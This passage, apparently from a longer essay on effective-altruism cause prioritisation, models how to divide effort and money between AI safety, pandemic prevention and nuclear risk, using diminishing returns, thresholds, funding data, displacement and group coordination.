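This is a power law, and returns are logarithmic in the special case where α and η are both 1. In that case, ten times as much money can go to opportunities at least a tenth as good. Cotton-Barratt's 100 problems roughly follow this pattern if people solve the easiest ones first.

When η is below 1, returns diminish more slowly. Doubling the effort cuts marginal value by 50% if η is 1, by 29% if η is 0.5 (a square-root curve) and by 23% if η is 0.375. Open Philanthropy used 0.375 in 2021 to model the returns to money spent by GiveWell, the charity evaluator, though it tends to treat its own grantmaking as logarithmic by default.

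The right value of η for existential risk is unclear. A funder can probably find as many mediocre research projects as it wants, which suggests a lower η. But important breakthroughs may differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, as Cotton-Barratt assumes.

### The best split in the worked example

In the worked example, the advantage of pandemic work shrinks as people join the field. If the two fields are equally tractable, returns are logarithmic and AI stays at 90 units:

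| Effort on pandemics | Value of the next unit in pandemics, relative to AI |
|---|---|
| 10 units | 2.5 |
| 15 units | 1.7 |
| 20 units | 1.3 |
| 25 units | 1.0 |
| 30 units | 0.8 |

The first 15 newcomers should therefore all work on pandemics. After that, the two fields should grow together.

A planner who could also move the existing workers would keep moving them until the next unit did equal good in both fields. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes this principle, which Open Philanthropy calls equalising marginal philanthropic returns. With logarithmic returns, it gives:

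effort on AI / effort on pandemics = (0.97 × 1) / (0.90 × 0.3) = 3.6

The 1 and the 0.3 are each field's value of b, in percentage points. Each is a tenth of that field's risk, because a 10% increase in effort removes about 1% of that risk. The 0.97 and 0.90 are the chances of surviving the other risk.

Out of 100 units, about 78 should go to AI and 22 to pandemics. Moving 12 units from AI to pandemics would raise the overall survival probability from 87.30% to 87.37%, about as much as three extra units of pandemic work would add.

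How to divide total effort and where to add the next unit are different questions. In this example, AI should get more than three-quarters of all effort, but the next person should work on pandemics because AI already has 90%. If AI is the largest and most important risk, that is a reason to give it the largest share. Whether it should also get the next unit depends on how its current share compares with the share it should have.

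The answer changes if AI work is more tractable than pandemic work:

| Tractability of AI work, relative to pandemic work | Best split of 100 units (AI to pandemics) | Best place for the next unit at 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 to 36 | Pandemics, by a factor of 5 |
| 1 | 78 to 22 | Pandemics, by a factor of 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 90 to 10 | About equal |
| 5 | 95 to 5 | AI, by a factor of 2 |

The next unit of effort should still go to AI if AI work is more than about 2.5 times as tractable as the alternative. Anyone who thinks the 90 to 10 split is already right is implicitly claiming that the ratio is about 2.5.

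These splits depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If the two fields are equally tractable at their present sizes, the next unit does 2.5 times as much good in pandemics whatever the value of η. But if returns diminish more slowly (a lower η), pandemic work keeps its advantage for longer as people move into it. The best split gives pandemics about 41% of the effort if η is 0.5, and about 55% if η is 0.375.

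People rarely know how tractable a field is at its present size, and they often treat a small budget as a sign that the next unit of effort would go far. How far it would go depends on η. Suppose both fields have the same curve, scaled to the size of the risk. Because pandemics receive a ninth of the effort that AI does, the next unit there is 9^η times as valuable, before counting the difference in risk. That is 9 times on a logarithmic curve and 3 times on a square-root curve. The risk from AI is 3.6 times as large, after allowing for the chance of surviving the other risk. The next unit would therefore do more for pandemics on a logarithmic curve, but slightly more for AI on a square-root curve. The two are equal when η is about 0.58. Neglectedness therefore deserves much less weight in fields where returns diminish slowly.

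Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a similar warning when he used logarithmic returns to compare work on different existential risks. In the technical report *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, he assumed that the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total effort a problem will receive before people need the solution. He added that his conclusions depended quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could change them substantially.

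### Benefits that arrive all at once

Some benefits appear only once total effort passes a threshold. For example, a treaty may have no legal force until enough countries have ratified it, and 99 steps of a 100-step mathematical proof don't establish the result.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that effective altruists' usual way of assessing charities fails for benefits like these. An evaluator calculates how much good a programme has done per dollar, either on average or for the most recent dollars, and assumes the next dollar will do about as much. They call this "myopic marginalism". The method works for mosquito nets, because one more net does about as much good as the last.

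They illustrate the problem with a farmer, Mnemosyne, who wants to clear a lump of hardened magma from her field. She can't lift it alone, but she can with the help of her wife, Scathach. The first worker adds nothing and the second adds a whole cleared lump, although they work equally well and the job needs both. If Mnemosyne has many more lumps and judges the next worker by what the first one achieved, she will never hire anybody and the lumps will stay. She should instead compare what teams of different sizes would achieve.

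People follow some harmful customs because everyone around them does. Foot-binding lasted for a thousand years in China and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. The first people to abandon such a custom tend to be worse off, so an evaluator who measured the results of a campaign against it shortly before the tipping point would find no benefit, or even some harm.

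The same mistake is possible with existential risks. Suppose a treaty to restrict dangerous pathogen research takes 40 units of diplomacy, and diplomats have put in 39. Their past returns are zero, but the next unit will produce the whole benefit. Once the treaty is in force, the average return looks excellent, although a 41st unit might achieve nothing. A technical problem could work the same way. If researchers need a fully reliable test of whether an AI system is deceiving its operators, and a partial test is no use, a funder can learn little about the value of the next year's work from years without a result.

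Côté and Steuwer accept that a threshold causes little trouble when people know where it is. A water treatment plant provides nothing until someone has paid its fixed costs, but engineers can estimate those costs, and beyond them each extra day of operation adds roughly the same benefit. Campaigners, however, rarely know how many people have to abandon a custom before the rest follow. Côté and Steuwer say that a Shapley value, which averages each contributor's effect over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined, would give the right answer in principle, but nobody has the information to calculate it. They conclude that donors may reasonably support either kind of programme, because evaluators can't reliably rank the two.

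They also reject the reply that donors should stick to programmes with proven results, because failing a test is no evidence against a kind of programme whose successes the test nearly always misses. In their view, rationality allows a donor to prefer the programme with better-known odds but doesn't require it. Their argument is especially strong for existential risk, where funders who insisted on a measured record of catastrophes averted couldn't support any programme.

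### A problem of unknown difficulty

A better reply to Côté and Steuwer is that an unknown threshold still gives each unit an expected value:

marginal value = (value of the solution) × (chance that the next unit completes it)

Cotton-Barratt worked out this chance for a single problem that people solve completely once they have spent D units on it, and not at all before then. He was interested in problems where nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test, he suggests that there should be no tenfold range of difficulties to which we give more than a 30% chance. He then assumes that D is equally likely to fall within any doubling between x, the lowest plausible difficulty, and y, the highest. This gives:

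chance of success by the time effort reaches z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If z units have gone in without success, we can rule out every difficulty below z. The chance that the next unit solves the problem is then:

1 / (z × ln(y/z))

Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution for D, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. This distribution gives a chance of α/z, where α describes the thickness of its tail. In both cases, the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the effort so far. Although the actual benefit arrives in one jump, its expected value grows roughly logarithmically with effort.

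Suppose that solving one technical problem would remove 5 percentage points of AI risk. All 90 units of effort so far have gone into it without success, and solving it could take as many as 9,000 units in total. The next unit has a 0.24% chance of solving the problem, so it reduces AI risk by an expected 0.012 points, almost the same as the 0.011 points in the worked example. The newcomer's figure for AI could therefore fit a field where each unit almost certainly achieves nothing, as well as one where each unit achieves a little.

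The result isn't very sensitive to the highest plausible difficulty:

| Highest plausible difficulty | Chance that the next unit solves the problem | Expected cut in AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 900 units | 0.48% | 0.024 points |
| 9,000 units | 0.24% | 0.012 points |
| 90,000 units | 0.16% | 0.008 points |

A hundredfold difference in the upper limit changes the answer by only a factor of 3. The figures in all three rows apply only if the problem can be solved. If the chance of a solution within the upper limit is only 50%, each figure halves.

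In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, arrived at a formula much like the ITN framework. If solving a problem is worth B a year, the field spends R a year, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y, then:

benefit per dollar = B × (1/R) × p/ln(y/z)

Here B is the importance, 1/R is the neglectedness and the last term is the tractability. As an example, Cotton-Barratt supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on nuclear fusion research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. Each extra dollar would then bring about $22 of benefit. If reaching that 50% chance took 10,000 times as much spending instead, the benefit would fall only by half, to about $11.

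Cotton-Barratt thinks that, because of the logarithm, differences in tractability will rarely change an answer by more than a factor of about ten, unless a problem is probably insoluble or clearly a long way from a solution. This helps with rough estimates, but it doesn't settle the worked example, where a factor of 2.5 is enough to give AI the next unit of effort. The chance of eventual success alone could make that much difference. If it were 30% for pandemics and 80% for AI, with everything else equal, AI work would be 2.7 times as tractable.

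The calculation needs a range of possible difficulties because a single best guess can give an absurd answer. A newcomer who was sure that the technical problem took exactly 500 units, and that the field would never spend more than 100, would think the next unit worthless, while one who was sure it took exactly 91 would expect the next unit to solve it.

This reply shows that a threshold can be unknown without making the next unit worthless or impossible to value. It doesn't defend the method that Côté and Steuwer criticise, which relies on past returns. The estimate now comes from judgements about how hard the problem might be, which they consider unreliable because there are few past cases and people disagree about which ones are comparable. They are right that these judgements are weak, but a weak estimate can still be good enough to rank two options. A unit of ordinary pandemic work adds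 0.027 points to the chance of survival. To match that, the next unit of work on an AI treaty that would remove one point of AI risk would need about a 2.8% chance of securing the treaty. A donor who can't tell whether the chance is 0.01% or 1% should still choose pandemic work.

### When effort should be concentrated

A unit of effort has a higher expected benefit than the one before it if it is more likely to complete the task. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that takes a predictable 1,000 units. Nobody can finish the task with fewer than 1,000 units, so early units achieve nothing unless others follow, and the chance of success may be concentrated just above 1,000. In another example, people know a slow method that takes 100,000 units and hope to find a quicker one. Returns are roughly logarithmic at first but jump near 100,000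 units, where the slow method is expected to succeed.

Rising returns change how a group should divide its effort. Suppose that two campaigns for equally valuable treaties have each used 20 units without success, and a group has 40 more to give:

| Total effort each treaty might take | Treaties expected if each campaign gets 20 units | Treaties expected if one campaign gets all 40 |
|---|---|---|
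| 20 to 2,000 units, with every doubling equally likely | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 50 to 60 units | 0 | 1 |

If the difficulty could be almost anything, dividing the effort is better because the first doubling of each campaign takes the least effort. If the group knows that each treaty takes 50 to 60 units, dividing the effort leaves both campaigns at 40 and wastes all of it, while putting the whole block of 40 into one campaign secures a treaty. A single extra unit would have no value for either campaign, so when returns rise, it is better to compare blocks of effort large enough to pass the threshold.

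Returns can also rise towards the end of a long search. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, the chance that the next unit succeeds falls until total effort reaches y/e, about 37% of the highest plausible difficulty y, and then rises. If a solution certainly exists and takes at most 9,000 units, a field that has put in 8,000 is probably close to it. But this depends on trusting the upper limit. A long run of failures is also evidence that the problem is harder than people thought, or impossible, and for most research problems that seems the more natural conclusion.

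Suppose that the only useful project for the pandemic workers in the worked example is a detection network, which takes 30 units to build and would cut pandemic risk from 3% to 2%. The field has 10 units. Twenty newcomers joining together would add 0.9 points to the chance of survival, compared with about 0.19 points if they all went into AI. A single newcomer joining alone would add nothing and should choose AI, unless their unit had more than about a 1.2% chance of being the one that completed the network. That chance depends on what other people plan to do.

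If others are going to finish the network anyway, an extra unit only gets it finished sooner. In Cotton-Barratt's model for problems with several funders, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is that year's spending. Suppose the pandemic field adds 10 units a year. One more unit then completes the network about five weeks sooner. If the one point of risk that the network would remove is spread evenly over a century, finishing five weeks sooner reduces risk by about 0.001 points, less than a tenth of the reduction the unit would add in AI.

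Few benefits are all or nothing. In the discussion under *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt agreed that complete success or failure isn't always a good model. A treaty that some countries refuse to sign may still restrain the others, and an imperfect test for deception could still catch some dangerous AI systems. A large field also contains many projects with thresholds at different levels of effort, so their combined benefit can be close to a smooth logarithmic curve even if each project is all or nothing. Thresholds therefore matter more when choosing a project than when comparing fields as broad as AI safety and pandemic prevention. The exception is a field in which one problem accounts for most of the possible benefit. Some people see AI safety this way, and for them the model of a single problem is a better guide.

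## How much effort each risk already receives and how others respond

The worked example's 90 to 10 split between AI and pandemics is hypothetical, but Coefficient Giving, by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, divides its own money similarly. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding and $65 million to biosecurity in 2025, a ratio of about 84 to 16. By September 2026, the AI work was on track for more than $1 billion that year, and biosecurity had already received over $150 million.

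The newcomer also needs to know what everybody else spends, and whether others will change their plans when one more unit arrives.

### Current spending and staff

For AI safety, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders as of 1 November 2026, and the forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts staff. The nuclear figures come from Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*. Longview advises large donors and runs its own nuclear fund, so it has an interest in showing that the field is short of money.

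| | Philanthropy | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | About $570 million (2025); about $1.85 billion expected (2026) | About 135 staff (September 2025) | About 110 staff at large AI developers (September 2025) |
| Catastrophic biological risk | At least $65 million (2025); at least $150 million (2026, to September) | Billions of dollars a year on general biodefence | No total |
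| Nuclear war | About $45 million a year (2026) | $2.3 billion a year on US civilian programmes (2026) | No total |
| Recovery from catastrophe | No separate total | No separate total | No separate total |

The AI totals are the sum of Manifund's list, which counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes small grants, and the list includes both. Some of the 2026 figures are targets, and the $200 million for Longview comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Many commitments also cover several years, such as Coefficient Giving's $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The field will therefore probably spend less than $1.85 billion in 2026.

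Companies have also pledged money to outside researchers. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. But the companies' largest contribution is probably their own safety teams, which are better measured by headcount than by pledges.

The field analysis estimates that the AI safety workforce was about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These numbers are rough. The analysis counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where one researcher estimated that there were 18 technical staff. It counts 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a member of staff thought perhaps a quarter did relevant work. It also misses many academics who study AI safety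 without using the label.

In 2025, AI safety philanthropy came to about half a million dollars for each person in the field. At that rate, philanthropic funding for biosecurity would support about 125 people, and funding for nuclear risk would support about 90. The true numbers are probably higher, because AI researchers are expensive and need a lot of computing. The number of people working on nuclear risk seems to be falling. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, describes a decline in the universities, think tanks and government offices that work on nuclear policy.

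Recovery from a global catastrophe barely appears in these accounts. Longview mentions "civilizational resilience" only among the other areas its nuclear fund will consider. ALLFED, one of the few specialist groups, studies how to feed people after a disaster that ruins harvests. NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that ALLFED's impact depends on people listening to it during a crisis and on others carrying out its ideas. Its budget would therefore be a poor measure of how prepared the world is.

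### What counts as effort on a risk

Estimates of nuclear security funding differ, even for the same year. For 2018, the Peace and Security Funding Index counted $51.9 million in grants, while the consultancy ORS Impact estimated $81 million, according to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*. Longview thinks less than half of the field's current $45 million in funding goes to the work most relevant to a catastrophe.

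Government spending makes a much larger difference. The $2.3 billion that the United States spends on civilian nuclear programmes pays for arms control, safeguards and threat reduction. Some of this makes a catastrophic war less likely, and some of it mainly does other things, such as keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. A quality adjustment counts such loosely related spending at a discount:

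effective effort = targeted spending + q × loosely related spending

Here q is how much a dollar of loosely related spending contributes, as a fraction of what a dollar of targeted spending contributes. If q is 0, only targeted spending counts, and if q is 1, both kinds count equally.

On the narrow count, nuclear risk received about a thirteenth as much as AI safety in 2025. But if each government dollar does more than 23 cents' worth of targeted work, nuclear risk received more than AI. By 2026 AI philanthropy had grown so much that the break-even point was 78 cents. (Both figures leave out what AI companies and governments spend on AI safety.)

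To compare all three risks, suppose that general biodefence comes to $5 billion a year and that AI companies spend $1 billion on safety work of their own. Both numbers are round assumptions. Effective effort in 2026, in millions of dollars, is then:

| | Targeted spending only | Related spending at 10% | Related spending in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,850 | 1,950 | 2,850 |
| Engineered pandemics | 150 | 650 | 5,150 |
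| Nuclear war | 45 | 275 | 2,345 |

Nuclear war is the most neglected risk in every column, but the gap between it and AI shrinks from a factor of 41 to 1.2. Pandemics get a twelfth as much as AI on the narrow count but nearly twice as much on the broad count.

If returns are logarithmic and the two risks are equally tractable, a newcomer does more good working on pandemics as long as AI receives more than 3.6 times as much effort. Under the narrow count, pandemic work is better by a factor of 3.4. AI work is better by a factor of 1.2 if related spending is counted at 10%, and by a factor of 6.5 if it is counted in full. The choice switches to AI once q, the share of related spending counted, exceeds about 8%.

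However, the effect of an extra dollar doesn't depend on how people classify existing spending. An extra $15 million is a 10% increase on the narrow count for pandemics and a 0.3% increase on the broad one. If that money cuts the risk by 1%, each 1% increase in spending is about 34 times as effective on the broad count as on the narrow one. Anyone who uses the broad count but keeps the tractability figure from the narrow one is in effect assuming that general biodefence has already used up the best opportunities to prevent the worst pandemics.

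Whether it has is a factual question, and the answer probably differs between projects. Drug stockpiles against anthrax do little to detect a new engineered virus, so their q for a detection network may be close to zero. Government work on vaccines that can be adapted quickly would have a higher q. The value also varies within AI companies. A team that trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may do little of the work needed to control a much more capable system, while a team that studies deception in AI models may do the same work a philanthropist would have funded. The simplest approach is to count only deliberate effort, as 80,000 Hours does, provided that the tractability estimate reflects the rest.

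### Funding shifts in 2025 and 2026

AI safety philanthropy roughly tripled in a year. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar in 2026 would do a little less than a third of the good it would have done in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for almost half of the increase. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Manifund estimates that it will give $250 million in 2026, but by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

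A few sources of funding have disappeared. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and a new fund replaced it. The Navigation Fund's plan to give $20 million a year to AI safety seems not to have gone ahead. These losses make small early grants more valuable, but BlueDot has stepped in, making more than 1,200 of them by November.

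The workforce has grown much more slowly than the money. The field analysis estimates annual growth of about 21% in technical staff and 30% in other staff up to 2025. If those growth rates continued, the value of another dollar has fallen much further than the value of another skilled worker. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Skilled work in AI safety is therefore scarcer today than the money to support it.

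The world may still spend too little on AI safety. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to avoid extinction, and conclude that current efforts fall far short even if the risk is low. Their argument concerns total spending on AI safety, and the world could also be spending far too little on preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

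In biosecurity, Coefficient Giving's spending had more than doubled by September 2026, which at least halves the value of the next dollar if its grants make up most of the field. AI spending grew at a similar rate, so the comparison between the two has changed little. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) has announced $100 million over five years for the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. That is $20 million a year across all three, and much of it is for protecting power grids and other infrastructure, so it lowers the marginal value of AI and biosecurity work only slightly. The foundation's first $10 million of exploratory grants, which it described in April, included one to Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work.

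Nuclear risk, by contrast, has lost a major funder. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about half of the field's philanthropic money. Toma (2022) reports that it announced in 2021 that it would leave, with a last $30 million to spend over three years. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that, according to grantees, nuclear security had the most acute problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving, partly because it has so few funders.

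In April 2025 a group of foundations formed a consortium and pledged $10.2 million in new money over two years for work on nuclear risks. Carl Robichaud, who directs Longview's nuclear programme, said in Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) that people might look back on this as the time the field revived. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, has since joined, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Carnegie has also continued its own grantmaking, with awards to twenty organisations announced in its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026).

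If all of the consortium's money is new, about $5 million a year lowers the value of the next philanthropic dollar by about a tenth. Changes in government budgets could easily have a much larger effect. The US programmes face proposed cuts, and a 10% cut would remove $230 million a year, five times total philanthropic funding. The last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, which probably increases the risk itself.

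The consortium's first call for proposals gives more direct evidence of what additional money could fund. It drew nearly 500 applications, and the funders awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in proposals they thought promising, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. "Promising" is the funders' own judgement, and many of the rejected projects may have been mediocre. But nuclear risk seems to be short of money and AI safety short of people, so a donor and a worker could reasonably choose different risks.

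### How displacement changes the value of a unit

All of these comparisons hold other people's effort fixed. Displacement is the withdrawal or redirection of other people's effort because one actor has added some. If a fraction d of an added unit is displaced, the field gains only 1 − d units, but the displaced effort usually does something useful elsewhere:

counterfactual value = (1 − d) × V + d × W

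V is the value of a unit in the field, and W is the value of a displaced unit wherever it ends up.

Suppose the newcomer donates enough to fund one unit of work at an AI safety group with several large backers. FAR.AI is a real group of this kind. It secured over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Suppose also that one large funder would have paid for the same work, so it reduces its grant by the full amount of the donation. Then d is 1, and the donation is worth whatever the funder does with the money it saves:

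| Where the large funder spends the money | Gain in overall survival probability |
|---|---|
| An equally good AI project | 0.011 points |
| An AI project half as good | 0.005 points |
| Pandemic prevention | 0.027 points |
| Global health | About zero, though it would save lives |

The donor meant to support AI safety but may have supported pandemic prevention instead, with a better result. Coefficient Giving funds all of these causes, so each row of the table is possible.

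Whether displacement should change the newcomer's choice also depends on where the displaced money goes. If money displaced from pandemics leaves existential risk work altogether, the newcomer should switch to AI once d in pandemics exceeds about 60%, assuming no displacement in AI. If the displaced money goes into AI instead, pandemics remain at least as good a choice at any d, because even with complete displacement the newcomer achieves the same 0.011 points as by funding AI directly.

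Jobs work similarly. Suppose a pandemic group hires a newcomer, who does one unit of work a year, over a runner-up who would have done 0.95. The group gains 0.05 units, which adds 0.001 points to the chance of survival. If the runner-up then takes a job in AI safety, that adds another 0.010 points. But if the newcomer would otherwise have taken the AI job, the two have swapped places, which adds less than 0.001 points in total.

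Near-perfect replacement is less likely where good candidates are scarce. If there is a 30% chance that the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the newcomer's direct contribution rises from 0.001 to about 0.009 points. A worker can therefore learn a lot by asking an employer who was next on the list and whether the organisation would have hired that person.

There is little direct evidence on the size of d, but MacArthur's departure gives a hint, because funders who step in when another leaves may also hold back when another arrives. Longview says that MacArthur's withdrawal prompted it to consider nuclear grantmaking, and Toma predicted a remaining gap of about $5 million a year after counting new entrants. That forecast implies that others would replace about 80% of the roughly $28 million MacArthur gave in 2018, or half of its final grants, which averaged $10 million a year. Longview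 now says that nobody fully replaced MacArthur's funding. An evaluation for the MacArthur Foundation found that many of the field's core organisations had made progress on funding, although the exit came at a sensitive moment.

### Budolfson and Spears on charities with large donors

Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears argue that displacement could make some widely recommended donations worthless. Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, write the marginal good done by a donation as a product:

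good done per dollar donated = (change in good / change in the charity's activity) × (change in activity / change in the charity's budget) × (change in budget / change in the donation)

If any of these ratios is zero, the donation does no good, however high the others are, and if one is negative, the donation does harm. Charity evaluators concentrate on what a charity achieves with its budget, but Budolfson and Spears think the ratio most likely to be zero without being noticed is the donation's effect on that budget. Suppose a billionaire tops up a charity's budget to $10 million each year. If a stranger donates $1,000, the billionaire gives $1,000 less, and the charity does exactly what it would have done anyway.

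The other two ratios can also be zero. A larger budget produces no extra activity if a charity can't find anyone to hire, which is a real danger in AI safety at the moment. Where there is a threshold of the kind Côté and Steuwer describe, extra activity does no good until there is enough of it to reach the threshold.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about how often the ratios are zero. One reply is that the billionaire still has the $1,000. The product counts only the change in the charity's budget, while the W in the displacement formula counts how the billionaire uses the saved money. If the billionaire spends it on another project that is nearly as good, the stranger has lost very little. This reply fails if the billionaire would keep the money or has much worse judgement than the stranger.

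A small donor's effect also depends on what the large donor has promised. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces a gift from Coefficient Giving that is more than twice the $418 million in grants GiveWell committed in all of 2025. A promise to fill whatever funding gap remains would displace small donors completely. A fixed commitment of $1 billion doesn't fall when somebody else gives $1,000, but it may use up the best opportunities and leave the small donor with weaker ones. In the forum discussion under *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026), one commenter suggested funding other evaluators and other approaches to global health.

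Some large donors make their gifts conditional on other people's. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new AI safety fund, on condition that other funders also gave $10 million. Until they reached that total, each dollar they gave brought the fund closer to receiving Tallinn's money, so a donated dollar could add more than a dollar to the fund's budget.

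Large funders also reject many proposals, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many, including good ones. A small donor who funds a rejected proposal displaces very little money, but either the project is weaker or the donor disagrees with the large funder about its quality. The trade-off looks worst in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving alone supplied about 70% of the philanthropic money in 2025 and should supply a little over half in 2026. In nuclear risk, with $68 million of promising proposals competing for $5.4 million, a donation is much less likely to replace someone else's.

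NunoSempere warns that funders who use one another as a benchmark can end up in a game of chicken, in which each holds back in the hope that another will pay. If they all hold back, the project gets nothing, even though a donation that seemed certain to have no effect, because others would pay, would have funded it in full.

### When early effort attracts more

Effort can also attract other people's effort, a case the same formula covers with a negative d. If one unit attracts m more units, its counterfactual value is (1 + m) × V − m × W, where W is now the value of what the attracted people or money would otherwise have done.

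Suppose that a unit of pandemic work attracts another half-unit of effort from outside the existential risk field. Its value then rises from 0.027 to about 0.040 points. If the half-unit comes from AI safety instead, the value is about 0.035 points, because some AI safety work is lost. A project that raises money mainly from donors who already fund existential risk reduction should therefore claim less credit than one that brings in new donors.

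Longview's favourite example is the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. Philanthropists paid for the early work that turned a general fear of loose weapons into a policy proposal just as the Soviet Union was collapsing, and the US government adopted it. If a small grant did bring about a programme of that size, m was enormous. But this is a single success, chosen by an organisation that raises money for similar work, and the many early projects that attracted no further support are easy to forget.

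More recently, Halcyon Futures, which helps start organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, reported that its 30 new organisations and companies raised $500 million in later funding. Some of that money would probably have gone to similar groups anyway, so the true m is lower than the ratio of later funding to early grants suggests. Coefficient Giving cites the prospect of attraction as one argument for spending faster now, because it expects more philanthropic money to arrive and wants organisations to be large and stable enough to use it well.

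So far, AI safety funding has grown more through long-standing donors than new ones. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had brought in few new donors. Some have appeared since, but most of the money expected for 2026 still comes from established funders.

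Attracting further effort matters most in fields that have hardly begun. The standard framework does not work for a completely new cause, as a commenter under *A cause can be too neglected* points out, and it is easier to ask what a first project would make possible. Work on recovering from catastrophe may be almost that new. If officials read it, a first good plan for feeding a country without normal harvests could lead a government to pay for trials, but a tenth would add little.

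The effort a field attracts can also be harmful. NunoSempere suggests that the AI safety community may have drawn attention to how powerful AI could become, and so encouraged people to build it. He notes that people in the overlapping rationality community helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success then attracted imitators. If that made a catastrophe more likely, some early safety work had negative counterfactual value even though its direct effect was good. The next unit of effort may be different, since AI already gets so much attention.

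## How a group should choose when its members face the same margin

In the worked example, one newcomer does about 2.5 times as much good working on pandemics as working on AI. That estimate holds everyone else's effort fixed, and adjusting for displacement only accounts for how others react afterwards. Neither covers a group whose members all do the same calculation at the same time. They have to ask how the group should divide its effort, as well as what each member should do given what everyone else does, and the answers can conflict.

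The philosopher Donald Regan found the same conflict behind a long dispute among utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) describes two intuitions that he considers equally compelling. One is that each person should bring about the best consequences they can in their own circumstances. The other is that any group should bring about the best consequences it can as a group. He argues that no traditional utilitarian theory satisfies both. He calls a theory that does "adaptable", as quoted in *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post on the book. The people who follow an adaptable theory, however many they are, always produce the best result open to them as a group, given what everybody else does.

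### Comparing two worlds

A group can answer its question by comparing whole worlds. In one world its next block of effort goes to AI safety, and in the other it goes to pandemics. The better choice is the one with the higher overall survival probability. Starting from 90 units on AI and 10 on pandemics, with logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the gains in percentage points are:

| New units | All to AI | All to pandemics | Best mix |
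|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 (all to pandemics) |
| 30 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.40 (12 to AI, 18 to pandemics) |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.94 (66 to AI, 34 to pandemics) |

The advantage of working on pandemics shrinks as the block grows, and above about 71 units the whole block does more good in AI. A hundred units would multiply pandemic effort by 11 and AI effort by only 2.1, but each doubling of AI effort removes 0.7 points of risk, compared with 0.2 points for each doubling of pandemic effort. A large foundation that can enter only one field might therefore choose AI while a small donor chooses pandemics, and they could both be right. If the foundation can divide its money, it should, because a mix reduces risk more than spending everything on either field.

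### When thirty people move at once

Now suppose there is no new effort, but thirty of the 90 people in AI are thinking of changing fields. Each works out, correctly, that moving alone would raise the chance of survival by 0.015 points. What actually happens depends on how many go:

| People who move | Split (AI to pandemics) | Overall survival probability | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 to 10 | 87.300% | 0 |
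| 1 | 89 to 11 | 87.315% | +0.015 |
| 6 | 84 to 16 | 87.360% | +0.060 |
| 12 | 78 to 22 | 87.374% | +0.074 |
| 20 | 70 to 30 | 87.352% | +0.052 |
| 27 | 63 to 37 | 87.306% | +0.006 |
| 30 | 60 to 40 | 87.279% | −0.021 |

If twelve members move out of AI work, the group reaches the optimal split. If thirty move, humanity is slightly worse off than if nobody had, by about as much as losing two units of AI work. At the resulting split of 60 to 40, the next unit does 2.4 times as much good in AI. If all thirty noticed this and moved back, the group would return to its original split.

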